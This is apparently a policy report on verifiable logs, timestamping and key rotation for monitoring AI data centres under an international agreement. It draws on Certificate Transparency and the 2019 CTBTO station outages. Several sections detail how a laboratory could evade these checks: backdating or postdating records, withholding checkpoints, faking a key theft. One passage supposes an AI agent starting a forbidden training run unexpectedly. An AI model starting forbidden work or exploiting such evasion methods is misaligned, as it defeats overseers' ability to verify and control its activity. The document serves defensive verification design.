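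When Chrome's team asked what to do, Ben Laurie argued that nobody could comply with the existing rules. If certificates arrive faster than a log can add them, its operator must either miss the deadline or turn submissions away, and he read Chrome's policy as forbidding both. Ryan Sleevi replied for Chrome that operators could turn submissions away as long as the log was available 99% of the time. He also noted that the certificates had stayed hidden for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules permitted. Tom Ritter wanted to give operators two or three strikes for lateness, but to remove a log at once if a bug made it leave out certificates until somebody noticed.

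A month later Sleevi (2016), in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, announced that Chrome would not disqualify a log for a single late merge, but would still do so for a split view. Google closed Aviator anyway, so that nobody could accuse Chrome of favouring it. Paul (2016), writing for the log's operators, said that Aviator would stop taking certificates at noon on 29 November, keep signing for another 24 hours to merge the last ones it had accepted, and then publish a final checkpoint. An AI agreement needs a similar procedure for data centres that close, because otherwise State B could not tell whether a log had ended or been blocked.

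The record since then supports Chrome's leniency. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures since 2016. In six cases a log never added entries that its operator had promised to add, in five it added them late, and in five it was down for days. Together, these were four times as common as inconsistent checkpoints, which occurred in only four cases. Ayer blames most of the failures on how operators had built their logs, and attributes one to a security breach. One of the later losses was at DigiCert. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported that an overloaded database had apparently lost entries, and recommended retiring the log.

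Newer logs avoid the problem by holding each submission until it is in the tree, rather than promising to add it later. This makes submitters wait slightly longer. When entries arrive too fast, the queue slows submitters down, whereas an older log would accumulate promises it could not keep. DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that Chrome has cut the deadline for these newer logs from the customary 24 hours to one minute. He had noted earlier, in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs in Chrome* (2024), that a short deadline also limits how many entries can disappear if a log suddenly stops publishing.

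A data centre could copy the newer design by refusing to start a job until a signed checkpoint covers the job's log entry. The laboratory would then have to describe each job before running it, and if the log stopped, new work would stop too. With hourly checkpoints a job might wait up to an hour, so the laboratory would probably choose to sign every minute. This is an extrapolation from the web, and it works only if something other than the laboratory's own software controls when jobs start.

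### Signing on time but publishing late

A deadline for signing checkpoints is of little use without a deadline for publishing them. Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, gives an example with a 24-hour limit. A log operator accepts a certificate, signs a checkpoint that covers it one minute before the limit, and then withholds the checkpoint for almost another 24 hours. Outsiders wait nearly 48 hours, yet the operator has broken neither of the standard's two rules, which cover adding certificates and the age of published checkpoints. Joyce argues that the limit should apply to the time until outsiders can see the checkpoint, partly because an operator could otherwise sign late and backdate the checkpoint.

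A log can also be available to some readers but not others. Joyce's discussion grew out of trouble at DigiCert, whose Yeti log seemed to be down for more than 24 hours to some monitors but not others. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert wrote that requests to download the tree had jumped from about 10 an hour to 600,000, and asked whether a log still counted as available if it blocked whoever was sending them. Alex Cohn imagined an operator deliberately doing something similar, publishing every checkpoint and proof on time but returning an error whenever anyone asked for the one entry the operator wanted to hide. That log would pass any test that looked only at checkpoints. Chrome measured availability that way until Ibarra Lopez (2023), in *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, announced that it would also test the logs' other functions.

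The time limit for the laboratory's log should run from when the event happens to when the agreed recipients hold the checkpoint. Requests for proofs and records should have a separate deadline. If a checkpoint is sent to only some recipients, they can sometimes fix the problem themselves. For example, if the agency has the ten o'clock checkpoint and State B does not, the agency can forward it in seconds.

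### One hour or one day

A short deadline causes false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 data centres loses its connection 12 times a year, for two hours on average, and that the chance of an outage lasting longer than *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/2). The number of alarms then depends heavily on how long the parties wait:

| Time from the start of an outage to the alarm | Alarms a year from 1,000 data centres |
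|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 11,000 |
| 1 hour | about 7,300 |
| 6 hours | about 600 |
| 24 hours | fewer than one |

The last figure is too optimistic because a few real outages are very long, such as the five in Ayer's count that lasted for days, but the pattern is still clear. Nobody could investigate 7,300 alarms a year, and inspectors who tried would soon stop taking them seriously.

A long deadline gives the laboratory time to prepare a false history. It can compute a new tree in moments, but it needs longer to invent requests, outputs and running times that agree with each other and would survive an inspection. If an AI agent unexpectedly starts a forbidden training run at 9.10 and the next checkpoint is due at ten, the staff have 50 minutes to decide whether to hide it and how. With a day, they could run something harmless on the same chips and base the false records on that. A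 short deadline does less against a planned violation, because the laboratory can write the false records before the run begins. Network taps that send out hashes as the traffic passes would leave even less time to invent records after an unplanned run.

The agreement could escalate its response to a late checkpoint by recording a fault after an hour, requiring the laboratory to explain after six hours, and permitting an inspection after a day. It also needs a limit on the total delay each year. In Joyce's discussion, Ayer proposed counting the time that certificates were overdue against Chrome's 99% availability requirement. That is reasonable for web logs, but 1% of a year is 88 hours, which a laboratory could use all at once.

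AI clusters break down often, so the laboratory can always point to a real fault when a checkpoint is missing. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, based on figures from the training of Meta's Llama 3. They add that the operator controls when its hardware "fails". However, issuing a checkpoint takes one small signing computer and a network connection, and a failed AI chip should not affect either. The parties should ask which machine failed and expect the laboratory to have a spare part for it.

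### The Russian stations that went silent in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. The company said the accident involved "isotope power sources", according to Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). Outside observers suspected that a nuclear-powered cruise missile was involved.

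Russia hosts seven of the CTBTO's radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles. The two nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to Vienna on 10 August, The Fiji Times reported. Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August, according to The Moscow Times (2019), and DW names Peleduy as a fifth station that stopped. *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that the CTBTO confirmed on 20 August that at least one station was transmitting again. DW identified Peleduy and Bilibino as the stations that had resumed, so Bilibino seems to have sent no data for about a week. Dubna and Kirov were still not transmitting on 19 August, nine days after they stopped.

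Russian officials told the CTBTO that the Dubna and Kirov stations had "communication and network issues". Many experts doubted this because of the timing. A simulation published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, showed the radioactive plume reaching Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works with the CTBTO, told DW that Russia might have switched off the stations in the path of the air from the test site. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion. But Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was outside the map of the simulated plume, so either Russia switched off more stations than it needed to, or at least one station had some other problem.

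Chance alone is a poor explanation for the outages. If each of the seven stations were offline on 5% of days, independently of the others, at least four would be offline together on about one day in 5,000. But stations that share a network can all fail at once, and Russia reported a network fault. *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, a 2019 guest post on Arms Control Wonk, describes the Russian explanation as vague. Outsiders could have tested a detailed explanation that named the faulty equipment and the stations that depended on it.

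Russia could not hide the explosion itself. Four of the network's stations had recorded an event that coincided with it, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia’s Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion*. In Dawn's report, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. The treaty's designers intended this, and Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) explain in *Putting the CTBT into practice* that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest.

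That overlap was weaker for the question people were asking in 2019, which was what kind of nuclear material was involved. Vibrations in the ground and air can show when and where something exploded, but only radioactive particles or gases can identify the material. DW reported that the cloud would have travelled almost entirely over Russian territory, where Russia ran the stations. Some evidence still surfaced. A University of Vienna (2019) web page about the accident mentions, in an entry for 26 August, fission isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident. State B would not have even this partial overlap to rely on.

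The test-ban treaty has procedures for such doubts. Coxhead and Jepsen write that a state can ask another for clarification directly or through the organisation's Executive Council, and that 30 of the Council's 51 members can approve an inspection. But the treaty was not in force, and a missile accident is not a nuclear test. Cooperation continued after the episode. CTBTO's latest annual report lists Peleduy and Bilibino among the stations where it was renewing equipment in 2025, and mentions a training course for Russian station operators in Dubna the same year.

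The parties to an AI agreement could test any claim of a network fault by checking whether the host can send a complete backlog once the connection is restored. If only the connection failed, the equipment behind it should have kept recording, so a gap in the backlog would undermine the claim. After a ten-hour cable fault, for example, the laboratory should be able to produce ten separate checkpoints, although State B would also want evidence that nobody had fabricated them afterwards.

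### Getting checkpoints out through the host's network

State A or its companies control every cable between the laboratory and the border. Cankaya and colleagues face the same problem with the hashes from their network taps. State B's hash processor sits inside the data centre, but State A would not let a rival's device transmit freely, because the device could hide secrets in the timing of its pulses or in the light itself. In their design, the laboratory therefore checks the hashes and forwards them. The laboratory's device reads the hashes and retransmits them on its own schedule, which removes any signal in the timing or the light. A splitter on the outgoing fibre returns a copy to State B's processor, which compares the copy with what it sent.

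The same relay could carry signed checkpoints, but the returned copy shows only what reached the splitter. If State A cuts the cable a kilometre beyond the splitter, the processor still receives a perfect copy while State B receives nothing. If the laboratory forwards nothing, the processor can detect this but has no other line to report it on.

The returned copies would be most useful after a gap. If the processor stored a record of each one, inspectors could later tell whether the fault began inside or outside the building, and so whether the laboratory or the national network had to explain it. To confirm that a checkpoint has arrived, the laboratory needs a signed receipt from the other end, such as a witness's cosignature.

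The parties could also agree on other routes in advance:

| Route | Usual delay | How State A could stop it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Seconds | By cutting or filtering the connection | Everyday delivery |
| Satellite terminal at the data centre | Seconds | By jamming it or cutting its power | Backup when the national network fails |
| State B's embassy in State A | Hours | By not handing the checkpoint over | Backup when every link to the site is down |
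| Courier with a memory stick | A day or more | By not handing the stick over, or by detaining the courier | Long outages, and full sets of old checkpoints |

A satellite terminal is the best backup for hourly delivery because it bypasses the national network. State A would object to a foreign transmitter next to its AI chips, but the terminal could stand outside the secure area, connected to the laboratory's relay by a one-way fibre, so that it could send only what the laboratory had already checked. The embassy route is slower but needs almost no equipment at the site. Diplomatic law protects an embassy's messages and couriers from interference, although the embassy needs the host's consent for a radio transmitter. Both the embassy and courier routes are weakest at the handover, because the laboratory's staff still have to give someone the checkpoint.

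The CTBTO's experience suggests that backup links solve only part of the problem. Its network combines satellite, cellular, internet and land connections, and was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and to maintenance at certain sites, where a second link would not have helped. Excluding those sites raises the figure to 99.60%. That exclusion is fair when judging a contractor that runs the links, but under an AI agreement, State A would have an incentive to classify a suspicious gap as maintenance. The parties should therefore count every missing hour and discuss the reasons separately.

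Lack of bandwidth would not excuse a missing checkpoint. A checkpoint with a conventional signature takes up about 200 bytes, so sending one an hour adds up to about 1.75 megabytes a year (200 × 8,760 bytes). A telephone modem from the early 1980s, at 300 bits a second, could send each checkpoint in about five seconds, and a printed barcode of the kind found on boarding passes could hold one. Larger post-quantum signatures raise the total to the 22 megabytes a year mentioned earlier, which is still too little for bandwidth to be a practical obstacle.

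State A could reasonably say that it lacks the bandwidth to send the raw hashes. In the most wasteful case, the taps would produce more than six gigabytes of hashes a second, which no courier or satellite terminal could carry in real time. The parties should therefore treat sending the checkpoint and sending the hashes as separate duties. The checkpoint must leave within the hour, but the hashes it covers can stay in a jointly sealed store until the line is back, because any later change to them would no longer match the checkpoint.

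### Making the host state answer for delivery

With so many routes available, the agreement could make State A responsible for delivery. State A would be in breach if no valid checkpoint reached the agreed recipients within 24 hours of the time it was due, unless a recipient caused the failure. State B would no longer have to prove who cut the cable or why.

Under such a rule, Russia would have had a day to deal with its network trouble in 2019. After that, it would have had to send the readings from Dubna and Kirov by another route or accept a finding against it, and nobody would have had to settle whether the stations had been tampered with. The duty would have to be in the agreement from the start. Even now, only 50 of the 89 states that host CTBTO monitoring facilities have signed agreements with the organization about those facilities, and only 42 of these agreements are in force.

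State B could abuse the rule by jamming the satellite link, attacking State A's network or denying that it had received anything, and then complaining of a breach. Delivery should therefore count once any two of three recipients (State B, the agency and a neutral state) have signed for the checkpoint. State B could still get its copy from the other two, and it could not create a breach by refusing to sign.

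A broken signing computer is a harder problem, because there is no checkpoint to deliver. A second computer with the same key could sign instead, but the laboratory would need a lock like Sunlight's to keep the two from accidentally forking the log. If both computers failed, the laboratory could report the fault through the embassy, repair one of them and sign a checkpoint covering the missing hours. Those hours would still count towards its yearly limit.

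A power cut across the whole site is relatively simple to handle. The chips stop too, so there is nothing new to log, and State A can invite an inspector to confirm that the power is out. If it claims a power cut but refuses the visit, the other parties can treat the refusal as a reason to doubt the claim.

The penalty for a missing checkpoint has to outweigh what State A gains by withholding it. A laboratory on the verge of an important result might willingly pay a fine, so it would be more effective to require the data centre to stop work whenever its last delivered checkpoint was more than a day old. This would give an honest laboratory good reason to pay for spare links, since it would lose some income in a long outage. A dishonest laboratory could keep its chips running while no checkpoints were being delivered, so the parties would need a resident inspector, or a power meter that State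 B trusted, to confirm that the chips had stopped.

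## Proving when a record was made

Suppose a cable fault cuts off the laboratory from 10:00 to 20:00. When the line comes back, the laboratory hands over ten checkpoints marked 11:00 to 20:00. Every signature is valid and each checkpoint extends the one before. State B still cannot tell whether the laboratory signed them hour by hour or all at once at 19:55, because the laboratory wrote the times itself.

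### Order and clock time

A log can show the order of its entries but not the clock time when each was made. A laboratory could write a year of entries in an afternoon and give each a plausible timestamp, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still be valid.

A Merkle tree fixes the order in which the laboratory listed its entries, but the laboratory may have written entry 8 before entry 5. Where the exact sequence matters, as in a laboratory notebook, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) favours linking each entry to the one before. An entry that contains another entry's hash must be the later of the two, because nobody can hash a document that does not exist yet. The laboratory could put the last checkpoint's root in every new entry, which would at least establish the order from one hour to the next.

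The software-signing system Sigstore used to rely on its log for the time each signature was entered. Users' software needed that time to check that a short-lived certificate had still been valid then. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that in the first version the time came from the log's internal clock, which outsiders could not check. The hashed data also didn't include the time, so someone could change it later without detection. In the new version, a separate service supplies the time, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*.

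### Two ways to misdate a record

Backdating a record means giving it a time earlier than when it was made. Suppose the chips carried out a forbidden training run during the cable fault, and that evening the staff invented ten hours of customer requests and signed ten checkpoints with times from earlier in the day.

Postdating a record means giving it a later time than the real one. Suppose State A planned the fault. On Monday the laboratory serves real customers but leaves some of their requests out of the log. On Tuesday the line goes down and the forbidden run takes place. Afterwards, the laboratory logs Monday's unlogged requests as Tuesday's work. This is harder to detect than inventing records, because the requests and answers are genuine and inspectors who rerun the requests will get the same answers.

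State B needs evidence that a record existed by a certain time to rule out backdating, and evidence that it did not exist before a certain time to rule out postdating. *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) gives a familiar example of each. An inventor posts a description to himself, and the postmark shows he had the idea by that day. A kidnapper photographs a hostage with today's newspaper, which shows the picture is no older than the paper.

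### A value at 10:00 and a cosignature at 11:00

On a normal day, State B can establish both bounds for the laboratory's log:

1. At 10:00 State B generates 256 random bits and sends them to the laboratory.
2. The laboratory includes this value in every record it makes during the next hour, and adds the records' hashes to the log.
3. It sends the new checkpoint to State B's witness, which cosigns it at 11:00.

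The laboratory could not realistically have guessed the value, so it finished the records after 10:00. The root had to exist before the witness could sign it, so the laboratory finished the records by 11:00. The value has to be in every record. If only entry 5 contained it, State B would know that entry 5 and the root were new, but entries 6, 7 and 8 could be weeks old.

Within each hour, the laboratory can still change the order of records or misdate them, for example by writing a record at 10:58 and marking it 10:05. Exchanging values and cosignatures every ten minutes would shorten this window to ten minutes.

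During a cable fault, State B could broadcast its values by radio, and the laboratory would need only a receiver. But that would not prevent backdating, because by the evening the laboratory would have all ten values and could invent records to go with each. The laboratory also has to send something to State B every hour, even if it is only a root read out over the telephone, so that State B can note when it was received.

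### Dating a record does not date the event

A record may list a medical research job at 10:20 and contain the right value and cosignature, even though the job ran last week or never ran. The laboratory could have written the text in advance and added State B's value when it arrived. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) acknowledges that if time can pass between a document's creation and its timestamping, the timestamp shows only that the document is at least as old as the timestamp.

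One proposal is to make the timestamp part of the event itself. A telephone exchange, for example, could refuse to connect a call until it received linking data from the previous one. Bennett applies the idea to video. A projector casts an unpredictable pattern on the scene, and the camera sends out a hash of the footage moments later. A forger would have to produce a convincing fake with the right pattern in that interval, which was much harder in 2003 than it is now with AI video generators.

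The random numbers a language model uses to choose among likely next tokens could help date an AI log. If those numbers depended on a value that the laboratory learned only at 10:00, the model's answers would depend on it too, and inspectors could check this by rerunning the requests. Cankaya and colleagues have both sides jointly generate random numbers for packet headers, and the same procedure could supply this value so that State B did not control it alone. Using the procedure to date AI work is an extrapolation from their work, and it requires the models' outputs to be reproducible.

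Monday's leftover answers would then fail the check on Tuesday, because they would depend on the wrong value. The laboratory would have to do Tuesday's harmless work on Tuesday, when the forbidden run needs the same chips. If the run occupied the whole cluster for 50 minutes of an hour, there would be time to produce only a sixth of the usual answers. The laboratory would have to either report a mostly idle data centre, which a power meter could contradict, or produce the missing answers on undeclared chips.

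### Linking the records of different parties

Haber and Stornetta wanted a timestamping service that could not issue a false timestamp, even if it colluded with a user. A user sends the service the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate that contains a serial number, the time, the hash and data from the previous user's certificate. When the next request arrives, the service sends the first user the identity of the new requester.

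Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next user for theirs, which should contain the first user's hash. They can keep checking along the chain in either direction. The service cannot backdate a document, because the hash would have to appear in certificates that other users already hold. It cannot postdate one either, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not arrived yet. The remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a whole chain of certificates, longer than a checker would be willing to follow.

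That fraud would be easy if all the users were companies in State A, so laboratories in rival states should share a chain. The chain places each document only between its two neighbours. If ten laboratories took turns so that one of them sent a checkpoint every six minutes, the chain would place each checkpoint within a 12-minute window.

Haber and Stornetta's second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which users, out of a large population, must sign and date it, so a cheat has to keep altering the document until the hash selects only accomplices. The scheme would not work with only ten states. If the hash selected three of them and State A's bloc had three members, one attempt in 120 would select that bloc on average, and a computer could make 120 attempts in an instant. Requiring signatures from a quorum of all the witnesses is safer.

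### Timestamp authorities

Most commercial services are simpler and require users to trust the provider. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard method. A user sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. The standard requires "a trustworthy source of time" but leaves each authority to say how it ensures accuracy.

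A dishonest authority can therefore put any time it likes on a timestamp, and so can anyone who steals its key. Adams and colleagues warn that once a key leaks, nobody can trust any timestamp made with it, although the authority's records may help separate real timestamps from backdated ones. They also suggest getting timestamps from two authorities. An AI log with several witnesses already has this protection, since each cosignature includes the time.

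A timestamp can also supply the lower bound. *A Web of Blocks* (2018) describes a design for linked records in which a server regularly signs the current time together with references to other records. Everything the server refers to therefore came before that time, and everything that refers to the server's statement came after it. State B's 11:00 cosignature could work the same way. Nobody can predict the signature, so if the laboratory includes it in the next hour's records, State B does not need to send a separate random value.

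### Random values that nobody knew in advance

State B can trust its own random value because it knows it told nobody beforehand. A neutral state cannot know this, because State B could have revealed the value a day early if it secretly wanted to protect the laboratory.

Public services called randomness beacons publish fresh random numbers on a schedule. In the format drafted by NIST, the American standards institute, each release contains 512 random bits and a time. The beacon signs each release, links it to earlier ones by hashes, and commits to the next value in advance. But Bennett points out that an operator can never prove to outsiders that it did not know the numbers long before releasing them. He recommends combining several beacons. State B, the agency and a neutral state could do this with the procedure for the packet headers, each publishing the hash of a secret value at 9:59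 and revealing the value at 10:00. Nobody can know the combined value before 10:00 if at least one of the three kept its own value secret until then. The hashes stop the last party to reveal from choosing its value after seeing the others.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that derives random numbers from measurements on entangled photons. Three parties each record their steps in a hash chain linked to the others', so no party could secretly rewrite its own chain without rewriting theirs too. The system succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over its first 40 days. But the equipment needs a daily break, during which a request can take about seven hours, so it could not supply hourly values by itself. The linked chains would be more useful to an AI agreement than the photon-based method of generating random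 numbers.

### How Roughtime exposes a false clock

Roughtime (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) is an experimental protocol for checking time servers against each other. A computer queries at least three servers run by different parties. It sends the first server a random number, and the server signs a reply that contains the time and a margin of error. The computer hashes that reply with a new random number and sends the result to the second server. The second reply therefore depends on the first and must have come later.

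Suppose it is actually 10:00. State A's server replies 14:00, and State B's server then replies 10:00, each with a margin of three seconds. The later reply gives the earlier time, so at least one server is wrong, and anyone can verify this from the signed replies. If State A's server had instead replied 6:00, the order would have looked normal. The computer therefore goes through the servers twice. State A's server then gives about 6:00 again, after State B's 10:00, which shows that at least one server is wrong.

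Two conflicting replies do not show which server is wrong. If the agency's server also gives 10:00, suspicion falls on State A's server, unless the operators of the other two are colluding. Ladd and Dansarie do not specify who should judge such reports, but suggest that a panel of human observers might. An AI agreement would have to name the panel.

The laboratory could also compute the number it sends to the server from its latest root. The server's reply would then show that the checkpoint existed by the stated time, as a timestamp does.

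### Whose clock should count

| Who supplies the time | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | It can date each entry as it happens | It can write any time it likes |
| The agency | Everyone has one official time for each checkpoint | A dishonest official or a thief with the key can backdate |
| Each party, when it receives the data | Each party relies only on its own clock | A delay on the line makes data look late, and outsiders may see conflicting times |

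Cankaya and colleagues choose the last arrangement for their network taps, in which both sides receive the hashes at practically the same moment and can each record the time. This works well when the two receivers are in the same building. If a checkpoint has to cross State A's network first, State B can record only when it arrived, and State A can claim to have sent it two hours earlier.

The best arrangement for an AI log is probably to have every witness record its own time of receipt and to calculate an official time from these times. With ten witnesses, of which up to three may lie, the parties can discard the three earliest times and the three latest. The remaining four will always fall within the range of the honest witnesses' times. State B can still rely on its own clock for its own decisions.

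Many computers set their clocks by navigation satellites, whose signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can imitate these signals and shift a clock without physical access to the machine. State A could do this to State B's equipment inside the data centre much more easily than to a witness in State B's capital.

A separate clock in the equipment limits how far a false satellite signal can shift the recorded time. Ladd and Dansarie give the rule that a clock's possible error grows by its maximum drift rate multiplied by the time since its last reliable check. A clock that drifts by at most ten parts in a million would be off by less than a second after a day and by at most about 26 seconds after a month. If the satellite signal suddenly differed from the clock by an hour, the equipment could ignore the signal and raise an alarm.

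### Allowing for honest clock errors

Clocks can disagree slightly even when no one has tampered with them. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. Roughtime servers that lack information about leap seconds, the occasional one-second corrections to official time, should allow for an error of at least three seconds. The re-timing that Cankaya and colleagues use to remove hidden signals adds at most a tenth of a second.

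An allowance of one minute would therefore be generous for hourly checkpoints. It would make little difference to State B, since a minute at each end would widen the window from 60 minutes to 62. The allowance matters more when someone claims that one event came just before another. Under the rule of Adams and colleagues, two timestamps each accurate to one second normally establish which event came first only if they are more than two seconds apart.

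If the laboratory's clock runs 90 seconds fast, a checkpoint marked 11:00 will reach the witnesses before 10:59. They should cosign it anyway, adding their own times, and report the difference as a fault, because refusing could stop the log over a bad clock. A constant error of 90 seconds is easy to correct and conceals nothing. Inspectors should look more closely at a clock that is accurate for months and jumps only when the connection is down.

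## Replacing signing keys over the life of a treaty

A dated cosignature is useful only while readers trust the key that made it. An agreement on AI could last for decades. In that time devices will wear out, a thief may copy a key, someone may break a signature algorithm, and a state that registered a key may cease to exist. Each event can require a new key, but they differ in who can vouch for it:

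| Reason for the new key | Who can vouch for it | What happens to old checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Planned rotation | The laboratory, using the old key | They stay valid |
| Suspected theft | State A and the witnesses, because a thief could also use the old key | They stay valid if a quorum cosigned them and the laboratory did not object in time |
| Weak algorithm | The laboratory, using the old key, if it acts before anyone can forge signatures | They need new timestamps |
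| A new state or government | The successor, if the other parties accept it | They stay valid, but the parties must settle who answers for them |

### A planned handover at a fixed size

Suppose the laboratory replaces its log key every January.

1. In December it generates the new key in a new device. It sends the public key to every witness over the internet and through State A's embassies, so that nobody can swap it on the way.
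2. In January, when the log holds 999,999 entries, the laboratory adds a handover statement as entry 1,000,000. The statement gives the new public key and the size at which the old key stops. The laboratory signs it with both keys. The old key vouches for the new one, and the new signature proves that the laboratory holds the matching private key.
3. The laboratory signs the checkpoint for 1,000,000 entries with the old key, and the witnesses check it and cosign.
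4. Each witness replaces the public key it has on record. Beyond 1,000,000 entries, it accepts only the new one.
5. Once a quorum has cosigned and the other parties have saved copies, the laboratory destroys the old key in front of inspectors.

Because the size is fixed, any checkpoint signed with the old key for more than 1,000,000 entries is invalid, whatever date it carries. This rule does not cover smaller checkpoints, so the laboratory could use a secret copy of the old key to sign a false checkpoint for 900,000 entries in March and date it the previous autumn. Inspectors who watch staff crush a device still cannot know whether a copy of the key exists elsewhere. The witnesses provide better protection because they cosigned the real checkpoints at the time and will not cosign a substitute.

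### Rotations on the internet and at the CTBTO

The slowest part of replacing a key is often reaching everyone who relies on the old one. The internet's root-zone key has changed only twice, on 11 October 2018 and 11 October 2026. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many systems accept a new key automatically once it has appeared in the root zone, signed by the current key, for a set period. IANA published the latest key in January 2025, 21 months before using it.

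Four days after the 2026 key change, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of trouble on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of the faults users reported. Mail stopped moving on some servers with older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and one router's built-in software had only the old key.

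Ten witnesses would not need 21 months to switch to a new key, since their operators could confirm it by telephone. But sealed equipment in a data centre is more like the router. Rotating keys every year would expose such faults early, while the engineers who installed the equipment are still around.

Sigstore replaces the whole log instead of changing the key of a running one. Its 2025 log has its own address and key, and the project plans to freeze each log shortly after opening the next. Users' software must not have a log's address hard-coded, and instead gets the current address and keys through a signed update system. Users should also keep inclusion proofs with the software they have signed, so that they don't need the old log to supply the proofs. Sigstore will give a year's notice before closing the original log, which dates from January 2021.

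An AI agreement could start a new log with a new key every January, and make the old log's final root the new log's first entry. That would suit witness software designed for one key per log. However, somebody must still store the frozen log's hashes, because inspectors may ask about an old entry years later.

In April 2026 the CTBTO sought a contractor to replace the system that certifies its stations' keys. Its *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) set deadlines of 28 May for bids and 31 October for the replacement. The contractor would also bring the existing certificates under the new system, shut down the old one and provide support until the end of 2031. Goods and services had to come from states that had signed the test-ban treaty, and bidders could see the technical terms only after signing a non-disclosure agreement.

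Some secrecy is sensible, but State B would want its own experts to see how a contractor handled an AI agency's keys. Before shutting down an old system, the agency should archive its certificates and lists of revoked keys. Without them, a tribunal might be unable to tell whose key had signed an old checkpoint.

### Replacing a key that someone may have stolen

The theft that led Chrome to retire DigiCert's CT Log 2 happened on the evening of 2 May 2020, when attackers got into the log's servers through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing many machines at once. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert reported the next day that they had gained access to the signing key. He thought they had not noticed the key, because they were using the servers for something else, but he called any promise the log had signed after 7 p.m. suspect.

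A cut-off time is a weak defence if it depends on dates that the log itself writes. A thief with the key could sign a promise at midnight and date it 5 p.m. Cosignatures would make the cut-off firmer, since a thief with only the log's key cannot backdate a witness's cosignature.

Browsers could drop CT Log 2 because websites had other logs to use. A data centre under an AI agreement would have only one log, so the laboratory would need a new key quickly. A signature from the old key would not prove that the new key is genuine, because the thief could use the old key to sign a handover to a key of his own.

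The laboratory should register a spare public key when the agreement begins and keep the matching private key offline in another building. If the laboratory suspects that someone has stolen its signing key, the witnesses stop accepting that key at once. The laboratory signs a handover with the spare key, starting from the last cosigned checkpoint that it recognises as its own, and State A confirms the handover through its embassies. A thief would need both the spare key and the cooperation of State A's diplomats to take over the log. The spare also makes it realistic to resume checkpoints within the 24 hours that the delivery rule allows.

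### A false claim of theft

A laboratory could invent a theft to disown a true record. Suppose its log commits to a record of a forbidden training run in March, and inspectors ask to see that record in June. The laboratory announces that somebody stole its signing key in February and that nothing signed since is genuine. If State B has the only outside copy of the March checkpoint, it will have trouble disproving the claim.

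The claim is much weaker if seven of the ten witnesses cosigned the March checkpoint within the hour. The laboratory received those cosignatures, and over the next 90 days it issued another 2,160 hourly checkpoints, each extending the one from March. To disown the March checkpoint, the laboratory has to explain why it kept extending a checkpoint that someone else had made.

A thief who had only the key could not have gone undetected for that long. If he had got the witnesses to cosign a false checkpoint, the laboratory's next genuine checkpoint would have conflicted with it. The witnesses would have refused to cosign the genuine one, and the laboratory would have learned of the problem within the hour.

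The agreement could turn this into a rule. A checkpoint with a quorum of cosignatures would become final unless the laboratory objected within, say, 24 hours, and a later report of theft would affect only checkpoints that were not yet final. The rule needs an exception for an intruder who controls the signing machine, because he could add false entries to the real log without causing any conflict. A laboratory that claims this happened should have to support the claim with evidence from the machine. The rule would not cover a checkpoint that the laboratory showed only to State B, because that checkpoint would lack a quorum.

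### The findings of December 2026

Replacing keys does not help if the algorithm itself is weak. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. However, they moved their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

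American officials had already issued a warning on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies said the discoveries affected some systems in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

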